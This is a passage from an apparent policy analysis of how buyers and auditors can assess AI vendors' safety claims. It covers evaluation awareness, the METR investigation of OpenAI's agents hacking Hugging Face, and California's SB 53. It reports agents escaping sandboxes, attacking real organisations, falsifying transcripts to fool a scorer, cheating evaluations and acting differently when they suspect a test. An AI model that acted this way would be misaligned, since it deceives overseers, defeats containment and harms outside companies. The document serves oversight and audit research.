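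*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, and all five ranked in the middle. It suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The costly-disclosure model predicts roughly this for a market in which buyers punish vendors that disclose nothing but pay little extra for detail.

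### What a buyer can learn by testing the product

A test of the released product shows a buyer how the model behaves with the vendor's safeguards in place and with the buyer's own instructions and tools. This is the right thing to test when deciding how to use the model. A retailer that wants to know whether an agent will issue refunds it shouldn't will learn more from a few hundred trials on a copy of its own refund system than from any system card.

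Good behaviour in the product is not a reliable sign of good behaviour in the vendor's laboratory. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the production ChatGPT system prompt and harness (the software around the model). OpenAI also ran auto-review over records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

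That benefits ChatGPT's users, but it makes the product a poor guide to how the model behaves in the laboratory. Suppose a model attacks infrastructure in 10% of runs without safeguards and in 0.1% of runs inside the product. These rates are invented, but the hundredfold ratio between them is OpenAI's. A buyer that runs 500 suitable tasks in the product has a 61% chance of seeing no attack, while the same 500 runs in the laboratory would include about 50 attacks. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, the buyer needs about 3,000 runs and the vendor needs 29.

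Suppose a second, much safer kind of model attacks in 0.1% of runs without safeguards and 0.001% of runs inside the product. A buyer who starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, and then sees 500 clean runs of the product, should lower the probability of having the dangerous kind only from 50% to 38%. A single attack would raise it to about 99%. Bad behaviour in the product is therefore much stronger evidence than good behaviour about how the model behaves in the laboratory.

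The example overstates how much a buyer's tests would reveal, because it assumes that the buyer's tasks are as likely to provoke risky behavior as the vendor's. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face break-in. Agents that could not solve a task but kept trying took increasingly risky actions. Ordinary office work seldom puts a model in that position. A buyer could make its tests more revealing by including some tasks that cannot be done with the access provided, and checking whether the model stops and reports the problem. These tests need a sealed copy of the buyer's systems, because a model that keeps trying may take risky actions.

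Product testing also cannot cover versions that the vendor does not sell, such as OpenAI's research prototype. All the most severe incidents in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card involved earlier versions, and Anthropic says it has not seen the final model behave as badly. A partner could have tested the final model thoroughly and correctly found nothing wrong, without learning about the escape.

Customers who build their own applications may lose some of the 100-fold reduction, so they should test the application they intend to run instead of relying on the vendor's figures for ChatGPT. They will still learn little about the vendor's testing, because the vendor's classifiers may remain in place and customers cannot access the test machines.

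Outsiders can find surprising things even with ordinary access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's newly released model through environments that offered tempting ways to cheat. The model seemed almost unbelievably honest. An automated grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice first assumed the grader was wrong. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. A company that checks an agent's work by reading the agent's own summary would probably miss this too. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

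### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, which also weakens all three sources of evidence: product tests, system cards and laboratory evaluations. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. It sometimes appears in the model's written reasoning, but at other times researchers can detect it only in the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial model can't see.

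*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute [UK AISI], 2026), published on 2 December, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's figures are lower, but they measure different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the latest of Anthropic's figures, from the Mythos 5.2 system card.

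| Model | Who measured | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Internal activity suggested that the model was considering whether it was in a test | About 29% of transcripts in the main behavioural tests |
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | The model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice | 43% of audit transcripts |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | UK AISI | The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% of cases |

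The 43% and 96% figures can both be accurate for nearly the same model, because considering a possibility is much easier than acting on it. Anthropic's earlier models scored lower on the stricter measure (36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5), so the trend is upward.

None of these figures shows whether the model behaves better or worse because of its suspicion. This is cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic measured how often awareness influenced a choice but gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the other results. The complaint seems fair, because if a model behaves well in 99% of tests but suspects it is being tested in most of them, a buyer most needs to know the size of the effect.

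The available experiments have produced mixed results. In peralice's test, Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs. When the tester added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. The gap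 between evaluations and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

These findings may conflict less than they appear to. The line in peralice's test announced a test and also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. That strongly hinted at the test's purpose, which is what mattered in OpenAI's experiment. This is only a guess, because the models and tasks were different.

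If OpenAI's result holds generally, some published safety scores understate how safe the product is, but the scores overstate it if a model like Fable 5.2 recognises that a test is about its honesty. A buyer usually can't tell from the score which applies.

Even vendors and outside experts can't always tell whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. In the hacking test that UK AISI reported in August, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better when researchers examined them for the same problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test. In separate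 tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research on its own initiative, but it could not rule out that awareness of the test had affected this result.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor way for a buyer to avoid this problem, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In simulated repeats of the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. Other companies' models produced similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to have believed that nothing was real. Buyers should likewise not dismiss a bad result because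 the test looked artificial.

Making tests look like normal work should help. During its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic replayed a week of real prompts from staff who used its coding agents. A customer could do the same with its own past tasks, which it knows better than the vendor does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three broad approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A customer can attempt fixed tests and adversarial audits on the released product and monitor its own use, but only the vendor can monitor training.

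The problem is also likely to get harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

### How much weight voluntary publication deserves

Vendors can publish quickly when they choose to. Anthropic released the Mythos Preview card six weeks after its staff began using the model, whereas a SOC 2 report can describe controls that were in place more than a year earlier. Vendors can also publish much more detail than a standard contract requires. Anthropic disclosed that it had flagged a tenth of its training environments, and how often a model reached the internet during training, although no customer had a right to this information.

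Publication helps other developers too. In July, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study it. Anthropic then used the details OpenAI published in an experiment. It deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating, then put it into simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is useful evidence that cheating in training can lead to such attacks.

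Vendors choose what to publish. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and that no industry-wide incentive is strong enough to matter. A vendor's motives may also be mixed. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow News in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first notice was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the tone, but a statement made for publicity can still be true. OpenAI also kept publishing unflattering material after the attention had faded somewhat. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported further cases in September, including models that fabricated information. OpenAI said at the time that it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

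Vague wording is a more practical problem for buyers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident has a heading that describes ExploitGym and similar tests as taking place "in a secure environment", although the rest of the report is about how agents got out of that environment. Adjectives like "secure" and "isolated" express the vendor's opinion of its own work. Readers can do more with a statement such as "attempts appeared in 0.05% of training episodes", because they can question the figure, compare it with the next model's, or ask an auditor to verify it.

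A vendor's admissions of failure deserve more trust than its assurances, since it has little reason to invent an escape. How far to trust an assurance that nothing else happened depends on how thoroughly the vendor searched. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This assurance is much stronger than the one in July, although it relies on a Claude model's reading of other Claude models' transcripts.

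Outside checking of these publications is still limited. METR reviewed the misalignment chapter of the August Risk Report, but its reviewers say they worked from the report alone (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument but not transcripts that the vendor overlooked. Anthropic noticed the transcripts it had missed in July only while gathering material to share with METR for a different and deeper investigation, so preparing for an outside check led it to correct the public account before METR had read any of the material.

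## What outside investigators have been allowed to see

An outside investigator, unlike a customer, can compare a vendor's account with the vendor's own records. The fullest example so far is the investigation of the OpenAI incident by three people from METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their 91-page analysis came out the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

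The report by Wijk and colleagues does not confirm OpenAI's report. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover checking its claims. Their work is more useful to customers as a detailed record of how much OpenAI let outsiders see.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and worked at its offices for six days over three visits. The agreement listed seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

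OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. This period left out the first escapes to the internet in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its data would probably care more about these subjects than about the agents' reasoning.

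The investigation also excluded the question of whether the research prototype behind most of the attack had influenced models meant for sale. The prototype itself was never meant for sale, but it could have influenced those models by, for example, generating their training data.

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR had published what it considered a proper investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wanted, which can be compared with what OpenAI provided.

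| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
| --- | --- |
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for 7 to 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
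| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreement |
| An assessment of whether the planned fixes address the causes | Outside the agreement |

The investigators couldn't use the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI staff supplied it.

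### Reading more than a thousand transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people could not read them in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, although it had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of the model lying to them but weren't confident they would have detected one.

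The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At first the model's safeguards against hacking interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them.

A customer's own auditors would struggle to get this level of access. OpenAI's standard audit clause doesn't entitle them to free credits, higher limits or a model without safeguards. Even if a furniture retailer got the same transcripts, it might not be able to afford to read them.

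### An incomplete first selection

At the start of the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 selected transcripts and part of the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and the full message board, which arrived late on the last day. On 1 August they submitted a draft in which they said they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the material was.

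The investigators tested how complete the set of transcripts was on their second visit, on 5 and 6 August. They took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They then looked for the agents that had written those 15, but could trace only three of the messages to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

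So most of the attack was missing from the evidence, even though OpenAI had willingly answered questions and shared data. The explanation was innocent. OpenAI had assembled the set by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, and that kind of search finds only what the searcher already knows about.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

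The larger set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They could also trace who had written and read each message, which let them reconstruct large projects that hundreds of agents had worked on together.

This is probably the most useful lesson in the report for anyone who commissions an audit. The investigators could easily have accepted the first selection and written a confident report about less than a third of the attack. The test that exposed the problem took little effort, and it required a second record, the message board, that OpenAI had not filtered in the same way.

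### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had deliberately created false entries. These showed a different action from the one the agent had carried out, or a result that the action had not produced. Wijk and colleagues describe the cases they saw as easily noticed tests. They found no agent using the method to hide a long series of actions, though a better falsification would also have been harder to find.

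The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the hacking test's automated scorer. They believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test did not do this. Agents seemed to try to deceive people only rarely, which is mildly reassuring about their motives, but a false entry misleads a human auditor even if the agent wrote it to fool the scorer.

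If 7% of transcripts contain false entries, an auditor's random sample of 25 has an 84% chance of including at least one. An auditor who treats each transcript as a faithful record would notice false entries only if they were as crude as these. The investigators' first automated search for deception missed them.

Logs are still useful, but how useful depends on where the vendor keeps them and whether the model can interfere with what goes into them. Some agents also edited log files inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded those separately. As far as the investigators could tell, the separate recording protected old entries from later editing, but it could still record a false result as true. An auditor would therefore want to compare transcripts with another source, such as network records from a machine the model cannot control.

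The same caution applies to the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator control of the cluster it ran on. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from 19 July.

### How independent the investigation was

METR took no payment from OpenAI. It is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted money from AI companies, although it uses their free credits heavily. It also refuses donations from employees of leading AI developers. This gives it strong financial independence by the standards of auditing, where the client normally pays the auditor.

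OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used. It commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

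Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that commentators asked why the investigators had only six days on site, and why OpenAI had limited them to the attack on Hugging Face when its agents had also broken into the company's own network. Some readers went further and objected to the word "independent", arguing that OpenAI had set the investigation's scope and edited the result, and could decline to invite METR next time if it disliked what METR wrote.

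METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and its investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction. But they stand by their substantive conclusions and say that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

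The critics seem right about the scope, and calling an investigation on these terms "independent" is generous. But the report is hardly promotional. It discloses that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that an automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. Wijk and colleagues also concluded that most of the models broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it, correcting the usual early explanation that they did it to steal the test answers.

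The second and third visits also count in OpenAI's favour. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back after they raised problems with the data, and supplied most of what they asked for on the third visit. It could have published in early August with a weaker report that raised fewer awkward questions. But the investigators got this access by asking for it, and nothing in the published terms suggests that they could have insisted.

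### Four developers, one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered more companies in less detail. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models in-house. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes.

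That was a week before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package service. A customer who read the report in May would have had good reason to ask all four vendors about containment, but could not have learned about the escape, because it had not happened yet. Like an audit report, this kind of assessment describes a company at one moment.

Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, describes a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary, indicates that the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but did not have editorial control. Buyers cannot read the private report on their own vendor, though they would probably learn the most from it.

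The table sets these two investigations beside a narrower review and a government test.

| Investigation | Who set the scope | What the outsiders saw | What they published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood Research on the OpenAI incident, August 2026 | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | Transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | 91 pages, after redactions |
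| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR and four vendors, by agreement | Internal models and non-public information | More than 300 pages, without the private reports |
| METR's review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic, in effect, because it wrote the chapter | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | A short review, with no redactions |
| The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5, reported in August 2026 | The institute | The model's behaviour in the institute's own tests | An incident report |

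In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, after two researchers with deep access tested the system for three weeks.

### Access for government institutes

The UK institute can choose its own questions, and it has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic and for itself, including the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. It later disagreed with Anthropic about newer models, which suggests that it is somewhat independent of the companies whose models it tests.

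In August 2024, the UK institute's US counterpart, which is part of NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes published results from joint tests of one model from each company.

These government tests mainly assess how models behave, such as how well they can hack or whether they will sabotage a task. An institute can do that without seeing the vendor's network. If an institute had tested an OpenAI model in June 2026, it might have learned that the model was good at escaping from sandboxes, but it would have had no particular reason to inspect the package service. A buyer therefore can't judge a vendor's containment from the fact that a government tested its model before release.

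The group of outside investigators is also smaller than it looks. The UK institute is one of METR's funders and partners, and METR earns a small part of its income advising the European AI Office. These ties may give METR some protection against pressure from companies, and they don't make the work unreliable. But a buyer who finds the same conclusion in several places should check whether the same few people reached it.

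### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic has moved towards giving evaluators permanent access since August, when METR's review of Anthropic's containment failures was still being planned. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". A Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026) adds that the team's six members have company hardware and office space and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over publication.

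Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It and other companies have signed an accord with the White House pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The first results show that outside investigators may see evidence they cannot publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could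 and could not discuss.

METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could still publish this disagreement, but an outside reader can't fully judge who was right.

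METR saw more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but it had to withhold most of the best evidence from Anthropic, while it could publish much of what it saw at OpenAI. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the subjects differ, since the speed of a company's research is worth more to a competitor than the misbehaviour of its agents. The pattern does make sense, though, because an evaluator working on site sees more secrets, so it can publish a smaller share of what it knows and its readers have to rely more on its judgement.

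*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues against relying too heavily on that judgement. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the OpenAI incident, wrote it in a personal capacity. She worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

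This seems right about loss of control, but containment is easier to audit. A competent engineer with access could check this week whether any machine used for hacking tests can reach the internet, directly or through another server, and whether a person reads every severe alert within 30 minutes. An auditor could begin with checks like these while the harder science develops.

### Proposals for standing audits

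METR's own proposal of 28 July is for developers to log cases in which agents acted against people's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. For the most thorough investigations, METR would like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

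The main weakness of this approach is that an incident must be discovered before anyone can investigate it. An investigator on call would have had nothing to investigate in the months before Anthropic noticed its earliest known containment failure.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes regular audits of developers' safety and security claims. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale could help buyers compare audits. METR's August investigation would presumably rank low, if it counted as an audit at all, because the agreement excluded OpenAI's practices and remedies.

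*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. A buyer who sees METR's name in a vendor's sales material should read the terms of METR's engagement with that vendor before treating it as an audit.

A third group of proposals would put the auditors inside the company. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers should have internal auditors, as banks and other large companies commonly do. These auditors are employees, but they are organisationally independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They check whether the company's risk management works and can act as a contact point for outside auditors.

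After the alert of 27 June, an internal auditor at OpenAI with access to the alert records could have asked why the run was continuing, without first arranging a contract, a visit or a redaction agreement. But the auditor would have had to look at the right records that week, and most internal audits follow a yearly plan.

Internal audit gives customers very little directly. The auditors report their findings to the board, and the company they examine pays their salaries. Customers would benefit indirectly, through better containment and records that an outside auditor could later test.

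### What reaches a buyer, and when

Customers get only the public reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy is a condition of access, so a customer who asks METR about their vendor during an investigation should expect no answer.

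In the OpenAI case, customers received the independent report 36 days after the company's first notice and three months after agents first got out through the package service. The investigators had the full contents of the message board by the evening of 31 July, almost four weeks before the report reached customers, who were still buying GPT-5.6 Sol.

The report is free and public, which makes it better value than most audit rights. The pages on scope and redactions are the best place for a buyer to start, because they show which questions the investigators could not ask. The investigators closely examined about a week of the incident, but someone who read only the findings might think they had examined all of it.

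If OpenAI had published the investigators' first draft on 1 August, customers would have had an outside account 25 days sooner. However, that draft was based on a selection that turned out to contain about 30% of the relevant activity, and it did not mention falsified transcripts. The investigators did warn in the draft that their evidence might be incomplete. A customer who only needed to decide whether to pause a deployment or change some passwords might reasonably have preferred that draft in early August to the better report at the end of the month.

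## What the law makes vendors disclose, and to whom

No law required OpenAI to give the public an account of the incident, so it could choose when to publish in August 2026. California, New York and the European Union all have laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but the reports go to governments, and most of the events that must be reported are far more serious than a break-in at another company. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

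| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Whether a customer sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, incidents | A "critical safety incident", which usually means death, injury or enormous damage | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority for the 24-hour report | No |
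| California's SB 53, internal use | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the vendor sets | The Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial services department | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days for vendors that signed the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
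| California's data breach law | Someone obtains certain personal data without permission | Immediately to the data's owner, and within 30 days to the people affected | Both of these | Yes, if the data is theirs |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors in a listed company | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public | Yes |

### What California makes vendors publish

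California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

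These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

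The framework has to cover ten subjects, two of which are relevant to testing: how the vendor secures the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A vendor can cover both without describing the network around its test machines.

Vendors must also follow their own frameworks, which makes specific promises valuable. If a vendor wrote that it monitors every hacking test and then did not, only California's attorney general could bring a case, seeking up to $1 million per violation. Vague promises are harder to break, so the law also gives vendors a reason to write vague frameworks.

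With each new model, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, which they can do in a system card. The duty begins when a vendor "deploys" a model, and the law doesn't count giving a model to another company mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. Anthropic could therefore give an unreleased model to Irregular, its testing partner, without publishing anything.

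SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If Anthropic had told a customer in May that its test machines were offline, this exception would probably have protected the company. Vendors may redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

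The law's main weakness is verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. SB 1047, a previous bill, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

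### Whether the July incident was reportable

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them clearly do not fit what happened at OpenAI:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury. Nobody was hurt.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The known damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the total.
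- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.

The fourth kind, which is harder to dismiss, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". It excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

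This exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article takes it to cover the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A test that invites a model to fool its monitors would qualify, and it would be silly to make vendors report every time the model succeeded. But ExploitGym is a hacking test, and OpenAI did not design it to find out whether agents would falsify their own transcripts, as some did in July.

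The agents that falsified transcripts apparently did so to fool an automated scorer, so a lawyer could dispute whether that amounts to subverting OpenAI's monitoring. Someone would also have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. A reasonable person could conclude that it did, because about 700 agents had broken into another company without human direction.

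California's officials answered no. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said he could not yet give a legal classification.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so the public did not yet know about the false transcripts. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. That is true, but this incident may still have been of the fourth kind.

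Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well because its models had an open internet connection by mistake and did not need to deceive anyone at Anthropic to use it. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's witness at the hearing, said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages vendors to report incidents with non-frontier models. Vendors don't have to publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so a customer cannot easily tell which models the law covers.

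Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained at the hearing that a very serious cyberattack could cause less than $1 billion of damage and go unreported. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

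Newsom's office answered critics by saying that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. The law requires a yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have to revisit that definition separately.

### Reports that stay with the state

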